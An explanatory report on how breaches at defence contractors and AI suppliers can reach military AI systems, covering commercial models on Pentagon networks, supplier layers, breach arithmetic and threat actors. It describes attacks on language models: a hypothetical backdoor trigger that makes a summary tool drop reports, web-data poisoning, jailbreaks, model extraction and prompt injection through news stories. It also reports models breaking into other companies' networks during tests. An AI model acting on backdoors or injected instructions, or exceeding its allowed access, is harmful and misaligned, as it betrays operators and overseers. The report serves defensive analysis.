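# Cybersecurity of defence contractors and the risk they pass to military AI systems

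## The companies that supply military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to detect vehicles in drone footage, predict which engines will fail and summarise reports for commanders. Private companies write most of this software. They also gather the data, train the models, run the data centres and integrate the parts, and several sell nearly the same product to banks and universities. A break-in at one of these companies, or a flaw in its product, can harm a military system that no one attacked directly.

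The public record is most complete for the United States, whose Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since 2025. American products also reach users outside the United States. For example, NATO has acquired the Maven Smart System, a US-made tool for viewing a battlefield and choosing targets, as Wei and Shu mention in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026).

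### The defence industrial base

A country's defence industrial base consists of all the companies that supply its armed forces. A prime contractor signs a contract with the military, and a subcontractor works for a prime contractor or another subcontractor. The same firm can be a prime contractor on one job and a subcontractor on the next. Commercial AI providers, which build models or AI services mainly for civilian customers but also sell them to the military, work as both.

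Nobody has an exact count of the companies in the American defence industrial base. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency puts the number at more than 100,000 companies and their subcontractors. In 2024 the Department of Defense estimated that CMMC, its programme for checking contractors' security, would cover about 220,000 firms, roughly three quarters of them small businesses. Contracting revenue is concentrated in far fewer firms. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) puts the fiscal year 2025 contracting revenue of Lockheed Martin, the largest prime contractor, at $76 billion, and that of Palantir, the data-analytics company behind the Maven Smart System, at $903 million.

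Small firms matter because they hold sensitive technical information. A twenty-person machine shop needs the drawing of an aircraft bracket to make it, so the prime contractor sends the drawing down the supply chain, and the shop keeps a copy on its own computers. Such drawings are often controlled unclassified information (CUI), the US term for unclassified government information that agencies and contractors must protect. An adversary can try to steal the drawing from the prime contractor, which has a security department, or from the shop, where the person who manages the network may also have other duties.

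Some young companies now hold sensitive roles in military AI. In 2025 a start-up called Enabled Intelligence won a contract worth up to $700 million from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery for US intelligence. Toh and Ayoub report that the work includes converting the agency's satellite and drone footage into training data for Maven. Workers draw boxes around objects in the footage and label them, and the software learns to recognise a truck from the objects they label as trucks.

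### How far the dependence has gone

At the start of 2025, roughly 80,000 people in the Department were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. They used models developed by the Air Force's research laboratory and similar bodies. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, later called these "homebrew, bespoke models".

The Department turned to commercial suppliers on 14 July 2025, when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract allows the Department to spend up to $200 million, though it could pay much less. CDAO (2025) described the policy as a "commercial-first approach" and said the contracts were for agentic workflows, in which software carries out a series of steps on its own. The four contracts total at most $800 million, less than a tenth of the $9 billion that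 the Department may spend on its main cloud contract. The model is a cheap part of a military AI system, but the amount spent on it is a poor measure of how much depends on it.

In December 2025 the Department opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which its staff can use commercial models. Google's Gemini came first. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Department's highest cloud-security grade for sensitive unclassified data, so they can be used with controlled unclassified information (CUI). Contractors also have accounts, according to the launch report from Joint Base San Antonio, so some companies both supply and use the same system.

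On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements on AI for its classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Some press reports count seven because the Department added Oracle later that day, after its morning press release (Breaking Defense, 2026). xAI is not listed separately because it is now part of SpaceX, as Senator Warren's office noted in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). Anthropic is absent, after a dispute with the Department over limits on military use of its model. OpenAI chiefly develops models, Oracle and Amazon Web Services chiefly rent out computing, and NVIDIA designs the chips on which most of the others depend.

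When the Department announced those agreements, 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, and CDAO (2026) put the number at more than 1.6 million in June. Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026) reports that on 22 September Mazol put it at 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel, about half a million of whom seem to use generative AI nearly every day. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that a day later the Department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke of up to 2 million people a week. The two figures cannot both be right, because the number of weekly users cannot exceed the number of people who have ever logged in. Mazol's figure is safer to use because it fits the earlier written counts.

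Much of what the 1.7 million users do is office work, such as planning papers and travel forms. But the Department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. Toh and Ayoub write that the military already used a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the February 2026 strikes on Iran.

### The layers of one system

A typical tool, invented here as an example, shows how the companies fit together. An army brigade's intelligence section receives several hundred items a day: patrol reports, translated radio intercepts, descriptions of drone footage, foreign news stories and social-media posts. The tool reads them all overnight and by six in the morning has written a two-page summary for the commander, with a reference for each statement. It runs on a secret network and is built around a commercial language model. Real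 tools are close to this. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a Pentagon task force built a Spot Report Agent for officials guarding the football World Cup, and the task force's leader said it cut one reporting job from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

The tool's model learned its general skill from a huge body of text that its developer collected or bought, then learned to summarise well from samples that labellers wrote or graded. Some of the material it processes each night is also commercial. Data brokers collect phone locations and social-media feeds and sell them to government buyers; the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location data this way. These suppliers control how they gather and check their material, and the brigade sees only the result. Their ownership can also change without the military's involvement. The Army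 has spent more than $100 million since 2021 on labelling by Scale AI, which has since sold a 49 percent stake to Meta.

The model developer uses the data to train a model, which consists of learned numbers called weights. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. The developer chooses the training material and decides when to release a new version and what the model will refuse to do. Wei and Shu argue that a supplier can keep much of this control after delivery through updates, conditions of use and the power to withdraw the service. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and a contract that lets the military keep a tested version would weaken their point about updates.

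A cloud host owns or manages the computers that run the model. Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services share the Department's main cloud contract. The military decides who may log in to the tool and what data goes into it, while the host is responsible for the machines and the accounts used to administer them.

The integrator combines these parts into a tool. For the brigade, it connects the model to the report feeds, writes the standing instructions that tell the model what to produce, and sets which documents each user may see. Palantir does this work under an Army agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Accenture Federal Services holds an $821 million order for integration work on the Department's War Data Platform, as ExecutiveGov reported in *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. An integrator is often the prime contractor, and the model may then reach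 the military through another company's product. For example, Anthropic has supplied Claude through Palantir's and Amazon's systems.

The integrator may rely on subcontractors for parts of the system. One might supply the component that translates intercepts, another the program that extracts text from scanned pages. Suppliers can in turn depend on other suppliers. The software company Applied Intuition, for example, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms, so a drone unit would depend on OpenAI, two steps up the supply chain. Almost any such product also contains code from open-source projects, whose volunteers are under no contract.

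The military operator, here the brigade, comes last. Its staff control which reports go into the model, who reads the summary and whether the commander acts on it. They can check a summary against its sources but have no practical way to check the model's weights.

Government agencies divide the same chain by component. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* has five headings: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. Agencies from eight countries back it, including the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations*. Dividing the chain by company has the advantage of showing who can fix a fault. The table divides the brigade's tool this way and marks where an outsider could gain access to each part.

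| Part of the summary tool | Who controls it | Points an outsider could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and bought-in feeds | Data suppliers and labellers | Websites and apps from which suppliers collect; labellers' accounts and work files |
| Language model | Model developer | Training computers; stored weights; the delivery of each new version |
| Computers and storage | Cloud host | Administrators' accounts; hardware before installation; the route by which files enter the secret network |
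| Connecting software | Integrator | Source code; standing instructions and access settings; support staff's accounts |
| Smaller components | Subcontractors, open-source volunteers | Translation and text-extraction programs; shared code; CUI on a subcontractor's own network |
| Daily use | The brigade | Incoming reports, news and posts; users' accounts; finished summaries and logs |

### Attack surface, threat, vulnerability, risk

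Together, the entries in the right-hand column make up the tool's attack surface, meaning all the points where an adversary could try to enter, alter, copy from or disrupt it. A point counts even if it is well protected. Some points, such as the copy of the weights on the secret network, are very hard to reach. Others can be used without a break-in, since anyone can publish a social-media post, and the tool will read it if the brigade collects posts from that town.

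A vulnerability is a weakness at one of those points. If the integrator's support staff log in with only a password, that is a vulnerability even if nobody ever exploits it. A threat is anyone or anything that might exploit it, such as a foreign intelligence service that wants to know which villages the brigade is watching. The integrator can fix the vulnerability by changing its settings, but neither it nor the brigade can do much about the existence of the foreign service.

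Risk combines the chance that a threat will exploit a vulnerability with the harm that would follow. A weak password is a small risk on a labeller's account that holds only public photographs, but a large one on the integrator's support account. Each new supplier adds points to the attack surface, but a brigade may still lower its risk if the supplier's well-run commercial tool replaces a home-made one on a neglected server.

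The harm is often the harder half to judge, because an AI tool can produce something more sensitive than anything it was given. Garrett Lee, who sells security products to government for the software company Broadcom, gave MeriTalk a hypothetical example. An organisation lets an AI system read its maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone then asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer is an assessment of military weakness that no single document contained. The two pages that the brigade's tool produces, and the logs of staff questions, may therefore need stricter protection than the reports that went in.

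## The argument that commercial AI enlarges the attack surface

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that armed forces make their systems easier to attack when they build them on commercial AI. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, and Meredith Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal. Most of their paper is about personal data, which commercial models learn from and which an adversary could use to find and track people. The security argument takes up one short section and concerns foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A sequel, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), criticises how the Department of Defense tests such models. Both papers rely on other researchers' experiments and report no new ones.

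Neither paper numbers its steps, but the argument comes down to four premises:

1. Military functions now rest on components that the military did not build and cannot fully trace.
2. Adversaries can reach those components more easily than purely military ones.
3. A compromise in such a component survives integration and testing.
4. A military-built alternative would expose less.

The first two are enough to show that the attack surface is larger, because every outside part that adversaries can reach adds to it, even if that part is well protected.

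All four are needed to show that the military runs a higher risk. If an adversary tampers with a model and the Army's testers notice before anyone uses it, the tampering harms no soldier, even though the attack surface was large. The risk of a commercial model also has to be compared with that of the alternative. If the Army's own model would have been just as easy to attack, buying the commercial one did not raise the risk.

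### Components the military cannot trace

The dependence goes beyond chat tools. CDAO has also put generative models inside the Maven Smart System and Advana, the platform the Department uses to analyse its data.

Military equipment has long had to be traceable. Records for an aircraft bracket, for example, trace the finished part back to the batch of metal. Equivalent records for an AI model would identify the documents it learned from, the people who graded its answers during training and the exact version of the weights. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models lack such records, and they pay particular attention to the graders. A grader who wants to do harm can give high marks to bad answers, and the model will learn from those marks.

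Developers publish little that would settle the matter. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on how much they disclose about their main models. They averaged about 40 points out of 100, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. xAI, whose Grok is on GenAI.mil, scored 14. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies, so the fall is hard to interpret.

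The index covers what companies tell the public. A company could tell the Department much more under a contract, but the Department might not ask. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether it would ask by following two invented programmes through the Department's rules for buying software. One is an AI system that recommends targets from images, radar and intercepted signals, and the other is an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

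The rules were adequate for the flight planner, because ordinary version records show what went into each release. For the targeting system, the rules did not clearly require anyone to record which data, training settings and weights produced a given release. If the system recommended a wrong target, the programme office might be unable to tell whether the cause was hacked software, poisoned training data or a model that had been tampered with. A single analyst made all these judgements, and they concern the written rules, so a careful office can still ask for records that the rules do not clearly require.

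Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, notes that more than 96 percent of civil and military codebases contain open-source software, and that Navy warships and missile-warning satellites run on systems derived from Linux. An engineer who suspects a flaw in Linux can read the code and find the faulty line, but nobody can do this reliably with the billions of numbers in a large model. Records of where the model came from therefore matter more, even if the military has never traced everything it uses. The premise holds for the products on sale today, though a contract that demanded full records would weaken it.

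### What an adversary can reach

Some ways of attacking a commercial model require no break-in. Developers collect training text from the web, where anyone can publish, and Khlaaf and colleagues cite research on how to get chosen material into such collections. An adversary can also practise on the public version of a model. A foreign intelligence service can open an account under a false name and try thousands of inputs until it finds a jailbreak, an input that makes the model ignore its restrictions. Attacks that work on one model often work on related ones, so the jailbreak may also work on the military copy. Khlaaf and colleagues make the stronger claim that attackers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models, but experiments on particular models cannot establish this.

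With the same account, an adversary can copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, or recover pieces of the original model's training data. An adversary outside a military network cannot do any of this to a model that exists only on that network.

Other routes do require a break-in, for example to a labeller's account or the developer's training computers. A large company may defend such accounts and computers better than the government would. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said in September 2026 that the military had postponed maintenance of its networks for three decades. Commercial AI may also help repair these networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that senior officials at the National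 Security Agency argued that the agency would find it far harder to detect and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems without Anthropic's Mythos model.

Good security at the supplier makes a break-in less likely to succeed, but it does not stop anyone from publishing a web page or opening an account. The AI companies' own record is also mixed. Khlaaf, in remarks on the AI Now Institute's site, pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Containing a model is a different problem from keeping intruders out, but these failures are still a reason to doubt how firmly the companies control their own computers.

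This premise is strong for attacks that need no break-in. For other attacks, its strength depends on whether a particular company is better defended than a particular military network, and the public evidence on this is inconclusive.

### Whether tests would find a compromise

Suppose an adversary tampered with the model in the brigade's summary tool during training so that it leaves out any report containing one odd nickname for a unit. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If a tester gave the model 10,000 reports without the nickname, it would summarise them well and the tester would not find the backdoor. To hide a troop movement later, the adversary would only need an agent to get the nickname into the reports about it.

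More testing of the same kind would not help much. Khlaaf and West cite the scale engineers use for safety equipment, whose strictest level permits one failure in every 10,000 to 100,000 uses. To be 95 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure. That calculation assumes that the trials resemble the situations the system will meet, but an adversary who knows the trigger can create situations that the trials did not cover.

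Khlaaf and West complain that developers and the Department test models for general abilities rather than for a specific military use. They contrast this with aviation, where an authority approves a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in general. The Department replaced Task Force Lima, which it had set up to evaluate generative AI, with a unit for rapid experimentation that has published few details of its testing methods. Khlaaf said in remarks republished by the AI Now Institute that the Department had also halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) approves of the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which then committed the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay". Fewer testers with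 less time will probably find fewer compromises, although none of this proves that they have missed one.

The rules are better than this criticism suggests. Lugo and Davis looked at five subjects and found explicit guidance for AI only on testing. CDAO's supplementary documents explain how to set standards for a system that gives varying answers and how to test it across the conditions in which it will operate, but an office that reads only the main rules could miss these instructions.

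They also deal mainly with accidental failure. A test in fog shows whether a model can recognise a truck in fog, but it is much less likely to show that someone trained the model to ignore trucks with a yellow square on the roof. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, concludes that a compromised component becomes substantially harder to detect once it is part of a working system.

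A compromise can therefore survive testing, but not always. The integrator may accidentally weaken the backdoor by retraining the model on military data, or an analyst may notice that a report is missing from the summary. If an attacker has copied a file, however, testing the delivered model cannot undo the theft.

### A military-built alternative

The military could train its own general-purpose model or many small models that each do one job, such as recognising vehicles in drone footage. In both cases it would choose the training data and vet the workers, and an adversary would have no public version on which to practise attacks. Khlaaf has said that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security threat than models built for a military purpose.

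The 2024 paper is more cautious, recommending that governments assess whether they can develop military foundation models without commercial sources. Khlaaf and colleagues also concede that such models would still make mistakes, and that an adversary who could observe a model's outputs could still extract data from it.

Cost is one difficulty. According to Dahlgren, the leading companies had spent tens of billions of dollars developing and deploying their largest models by 2024. Lugo and Davis put the Department's entire fiscal year 2026 budget for AI and autonomy, including drones, at $13.4 billion.

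A military model would probably also lag behind commercial ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that, during Anthropic's dispute with the Department, unnamed insiders said ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok might need months to come close to Claude for military work. These insiders may have had an interest in the outcome. But if OpenAI and Google would need months, a government laboratory would probably need longer. The delay also matters for security, because a weaker model finds fewer flaws in the military's networks. The new model would also have to run on those networks, with the postponed maintenance that Stanton described.

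These objections are much weaker against small models. A program that only recognises vehicles is far cheaper than a rival to ChatGPT, and it does not have to keep up with one. Large commercial models are also sometimes not an option. The leading ones need a connection to the cloud, which makes them unreliable for troops in the field (Defense One, 2026). But small military models have outside suppliers too. Even if the military owned every model in Maven, an adversary could attack its vehicle detection through Enabled Intelligence, which labels the footage.

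Open models, whose developers publish the weights, are a middle option. Dahlgren argues that the military could run them on its own computers without having to certify the developer, that several companies could compete to maintain them, and that outsiders could examine them for weaknesses. He calls the evidence preliminary.

Open weights do not solve the problem of tracing, because a developer can publish them without disclosing the training data. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are among the most influential open developers, averaged only 30 points in Wan and colleagues' index. An adversary can also download the weights and practise attacks on them where the developer cannot detect it. The provider of a commercial service can at least watch for suspicious accounts.

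The case for a military-built alternative is therefore plausible for single tasks but unproven for general-purpose models. Khlaaf and colleagues do not measure how exposed commercial or military-built models would be, so the claim that commercial models carry higher risk remains open.

### The arithmetic of many suppliers

A short calculation shows why the number of suppliers matters. Suppose that each of a system's *n* suppliers has the same chance *p* of a breach in a given year. One supplier gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. If breaches are independent, all of them get through with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one suffers a breach is therefore

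1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 50 suppliers has a 2 percent chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the 2 percent rate. The table gives results for other values.

| Chance of a breach at each supplier, per year | 10 suppliers | 50 suppliers | 100 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
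| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

Better security at each company greatly reduces the overall risk of a breach. If each supplier has a 0.5 percent chance of being breached, even 100 suppliers are less likely to have at least one breach than 50 suppliers with a 2 percent chance each.

The formula assumes that all suppliers are equally vulnerable. Because real suppliers differ, its result is slightly too low. Suppose 49 suppliers each have a 1 percent chance of being breached and one badly run supplier has a 51 percent chance. The average is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one breach rises to about 70 percent.

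The assumption that breaches are independent is more doubtful. Many suppliers use the same cloud, the same software and the same few models, and *SoK* warns that a single compromise of a shared model or service can affect many of the systems that rely on it. Sharing can therefore make breaches less frequent but much more damaging. Suppose that each of the 50 companies has a 1 percent chance of a breach through its own mistakes, and that all 50 use one cloud service with a 1 percent chance of a breach that exposes them all. Each company's total chance is still about 2 percent. The chance of at least one breach is about 40 percent, down from 64 percent if breaches were independent, but there is now a 1 percent chance that all 50 companies are breached together, which would practically never happen with independent breaches.

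The formula also counts every breach, including those that never reach the military. Most of the 50 companies may hold nothing that an adversary could use against the system. If *q* is the chance that a breach at a supplier harms the military system, the chance of at least one harmful breach is 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. With 50 suppliers and *p* at 2 percent, that chance is about 5 percent a year if *q* is 5 percent, and about 18 percent if *q* is 20 percent. Testing and careful integration reduce *q*, so the premise about testing matters as much as the number of suppliers.

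The same calculation applies to a single government laboratory that builds the model without outside suppliers, assuming any breach there harms the system. If the laboratory has a 5 percent chance of a breach each year, it is no safer than the 50 companies with *q* at 5 percent. If its chance is 1 percent, it is about five times safer. Whether the military should build its own model therefore depends on how well the laboratory defends itself as well as on the number of suppliers, and Stanton's account of military networks is not encouraging.

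### Three systems

The argument looks stronger for some systems than for others. Three examples cover much of the range: a commercial model on a classified network; EdgeRunner 20B, which the small US contractor EdgeRunner AI built from open weights; and a model that a government trains itself on web text. The table assumes that all three run without an internet connection. "Open" means that an adversary can try the route, whether or not the attempt would succeed.

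| Route for an adversary | Commercial model on a classified network | EdgeRunner 20B | Government model trained on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant material on the public web before training | Open | Open | Open |
| Practise on a public version | Open, on a related version | Open, on the published base model | Closed |
| Break into an outside company before delivery | Open | Open | Partly open, through labellers, shared code and chips |
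| Change the model remotely after delivery | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Hide instructions in the material the model reads | Open | Open | Open |

#### A frozen commercial model

Anthropic's Claude is the best-documented example of a commercial model on a classified network. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it cannot see what its model is doing, control it or shut it down once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Anthropic had a reason to stress these points, because it was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier through which an adversary could sabotage or subvert a system.

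If the description is right, isolation removes a real danger. In July 2025 xAI changed the standing instructions of the public version of Grok, and the model began to praise Hitler. Khlaaf cites this as evidence that AI companies have too much control over military systems. The example supports that claim for a model that the company runs and updates itself, but a frozen copy on a classified network would have behaved as before, because xAI could not have changed its instructions.

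Isolation does not protect against tampering before delivery, or against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. If the brigade's tool takes in foreign news stories every night, an adversary can hide an instruction in one of them, and the story will enter the secret network with the rest.

Other companies also have access to an isolated model. Fortune (2026) reported that Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the systems that hosted Claude. An adversary who compromised either company might therefore reach the model without breaching Anthropic.

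Freezing the model also leaves it vulnerable to newly discovered jailbreaks until the military accepts a new version, which itself needs testing. But the version in use is the one the testers examined, so the claim that a compromise survives testing is easiest to dispute for a frozen model. The frozen model still has a larger attack surface than a purely military one would, although a military-built model on the same network would be exposed to the same instructions hidden in news stories.

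#### A small model built from open weights

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model of the same name that runs on a laptop or a local server. Its developers took gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published, and trained it further on 1.6 million questions and answers drawn from military documents and websites. Language models wrote the questions and answers, and another language model checked them. The developers used Axolotl, an open-source program, to train the model and a tool from NVIDIA to compress it.

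A soldier using the laptop deals only with EdgeRunner AI, a small American company, but an adversary could also look for a way in through OpenAI's original training data, the military websites, the models that wrote the questions, Axolotl or NVIDIA's tool. Users of other open models have been attacked this way. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes how a criminal group published a malicious extension for ComfyUI, a popular program for running open image models. The extension stole the login details of anyone who installed it. The image model's weights were fine, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

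EdgeRunner's test results bear on the claim that separate models lag behind. The company compared its model, EdgeRunner 20B, with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 in four military subjects, at three levels of reasoning. EdgeRunner 20B was significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven showed no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the models are equal, because a small test could easily miss a real gap. The cyber test had only 142 questions, and at the middle level EdgeRunner 20B made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5, with a standard error of 56 percentage points.

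The company also designed the tests, used a language model to grade the answers and keeps the questions secret for national security reasons, although it offers US service members and civil servants an audit. The results suggest that a small model can answer military doctrine questions roughly as well as a leading commercial model of 2025. They are weaker evidence about whether a military could do without commercial developers, since this model began as an OpenAI model.

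#### A government model trained on the web

A defence ministry could train a language model in its own data centre, with its own staff, on text collected from the public web. No company could withdraw or change the model, and no adversary could buy an account to practise attacks on it. Judged only by ownership, this model would be the military-built alternative that Khlaaf and colleagues have in mind.

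The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarises a US research programme on hidden backdoors, lists three places where someone could insert one: the training data, including web-scale collections; the platform of an AI-as-a-service company; and an organisation's own premises during development. An organisation that builds its own model avoids the second, but an adversary can still insert a backdoor on its premises or plant material in the training text, which comes from the same place as OpenAI's.

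If the ministry trained only on documents it trusts, it would close the route through planted web pages, but it would probably have too little text for a general-purpose model. EdgeRunner AI had 1.6 million records about military subjects and still started from OpenAI's weights. The ministry can, however, train a single-task model such as a vehicle detector largely on its own drone footage, and record which aircraft took each picture and who labelled it. An adversary would then have to interfere with the footage, the labels or the training computers, and the ministry could search its records if the detector began to miss trucks.

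## How a breach at a contractor reaches military systems

A breach at a contractor can harm a military system in four ways, depending on what the intruder is able to do. The intruder can steal designs or data, use access the military has given the contractor, tamper with software before delivery, or stop the contractor from working. A military system can also be exposed without a break-in at the contractor if the product already has a weakness when the military receives it.

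| Route | What the attacker must manage at the contractor | What crosses into the military system |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of designs and data | Read files or email | Nothing; the harm comes when the adversary uses what it has learned |
| Misuse of trusted access | Control an account or a person that the military system accepts | The attacker's own commands |
| Tampering with software or updates | Change code before the contractor ships it | An altered product, which the military installs itself |
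| Disruption of production or service | Stop computers or machines | Nothing; parts, payments or services fail to arrive |
| Weakness in the delivered product | Nothing | A flaw that anyone who finds it can use |

### Who attacks defence suppliers

In May 2025 a group of governments warned that Russian hackers were breaking into Western logistics and technology companies, including email providers, to gather intelligence on the war in Ukraine. The hackers had also got into cameras at Ukrainian border crossings to follow aid shipments, and had targeted at least one supplier of components for railway control systems, according to a Register article reposted on SoylentNews. A railway supplier's systems can reveal when weapons are moving, even though the supplier may not think of itself as part of the defence industrial base.

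A month later four US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, warned that Iranian hackers might attack American companies. They said defence contractors with holdings in Israeli research and defence firms, or relationships with them, were at increased risk. Lyngaas (2025) noted in *Iranian hackers could target American defense companies working in Israel* that nobody had yet reported a high-impact Iranian hack of a US organisation after the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites that month.

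Google's threat analysts published a broader survey in February 2026. They described attacks by state-backed groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and SecurityWeek's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns* adds criminals and politically motivated hackers to the list. Chinese groups were the most active by volume, according to Phillips (2026), in *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies*. The Hacker News (2026) lists four patterns in Google's findings:

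- attacks on companies whose technology is in use on the battlefield in Ukraine;
- direct approaches to employees and abuse of the hiring process, by North Korean and Iranian groups;
- entry by Chinese groups through edge devices, such as the firewalls that connect a company to the internet;
- breaches of manufacturers, which create a risk for the companies they supply.

Google sells security services and also supplies AI to the Department of Defense, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its analysts can count only the attacks they detect, and a ranking by volume does not measure how much harm each group did.

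Luke McNamara, a senior analyst, said in Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption* that contractors still wrongly believe attackers care only about large companies. He said attackers also target start-ups with niche products and makers of components with both civilian and military uses, such as drone parts. Some attackers have no interest in defence. NDTV's *State-Backed Hackers Target Defence Workers, Google Warns* mentions a rise in extortion against makers of car parts and ball bearings. A ransomware attack on a ball-bearing maker can delay an armoured vehicle even if the attacker doesn't know the company's parts are used in one.

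A small supplier can also be the easiest way into a larger target. Candan Bolukbas, who once tested network defences for NATO, told The Register about an exercise against a power grid in Kyiv. Most of the grid's systems had no connection to outside networks. He found 20 of the grid's suppliers, picked the one that looked easiest to breach and used it to reach the grid's control panel. The story rests on his word, and it also promotes the company he now runs, which assesses suppliers' security. But the method makes sense, because an attacker who can compare suppliers will start with the weakest. The earlier calculation with 50 suppliers did not allow for this.

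### Theft of designs and data

Theft usually begins when an intruder sends a contractor's employee a message with a link to a false login page or an infected attachment. The intruder then uses the stolen password or infected computer to explore the contractor's network and copies whatever seems valuable. None of this happens on the military's computers, so its security staff have nothing to detect.

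In 2026, attackers used a fake Microsoft login page to steal the password of an employee at IEH Corporation, a US maker of electrical connectors for defence equipment, according to TechRadar's *Top US defense device maker IEH Corporation admits hackers broke into its systems*. They then opened the employee's mailbox, which contained sensitive defence-related messages and technical documents. The company had to remove malicious mailbox rules, which an intruder can use to forward new messages or hide replies.

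A longer intrusion began in July 2026, when an employee of a European naval shipbuilder opened an emailed Word document. Over the following week, the hackers explored the company's internal network, tried to steal login details and returned repeatedly to one computer. The security company Symantec attributed the campaign to APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, which also broke into a maker of military aircraft engines. Antoniuk (2026), in *Defense contractors in two NATO allies hacked in recent Russia-linked campaign*, dates the activity from 24 July to 24 September, although the researchers could not establish whether the hackers had access throughout. Login details and knowledge of a network help an intruder to copy designs, and also to return later and cause damage. McNamara says that hackers who target defence suppliers often have both aims, stealing research while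 preparing access for a future war.

Theft from an AI supplier could do harm in the same way as theft from suppliers of connectors, ships and engines, and the useful files might be routine ones. For example, a subcontractor's test report might list the conditions in which a vehicle detector fails. An adversary who had read the report could park its trucks in those conditions to avoid detection, without tampering with the software.

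Hackers have to read stolen emails before they can use them, and AI reduces the work involved. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, reports that Google found Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI platforms to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks.

### Misuse of trusted access

Contractors often hold accounts on the military systems they maintain. An attacker who steals such an account, or recruits the person who uses it, can do whatever the account allows, and the activity looks like ordinary maintenance.

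The best-documented recent case is an opening that nobody has proved an adversary used. In July 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Department of Defense's cloud systems. The Department allows only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle its sensitive data. Microsoft's solution was to put an American, called a digital escort, between the engineer and the system. A typical job went like this:

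1. A cloud product needed maintenance, such as a firewall update, and an engineer in China filed an online ticket to take on the work.
2. An escort in the United States, with a security clearance, picked up the ticket.
3. The two met on a video call.
4. The engineer sent the escort the necessary commands.
5. The escort copied the commands into the government's cloud.

The arrangement protected the system only if the escort could recognise a harmful command. One job advertisement for escorts offered pay from $18 an hour and listed a security clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said that escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. A team of about 50 escorts at one staffing company handled hundreds of exchanges with engineers in China every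 month.

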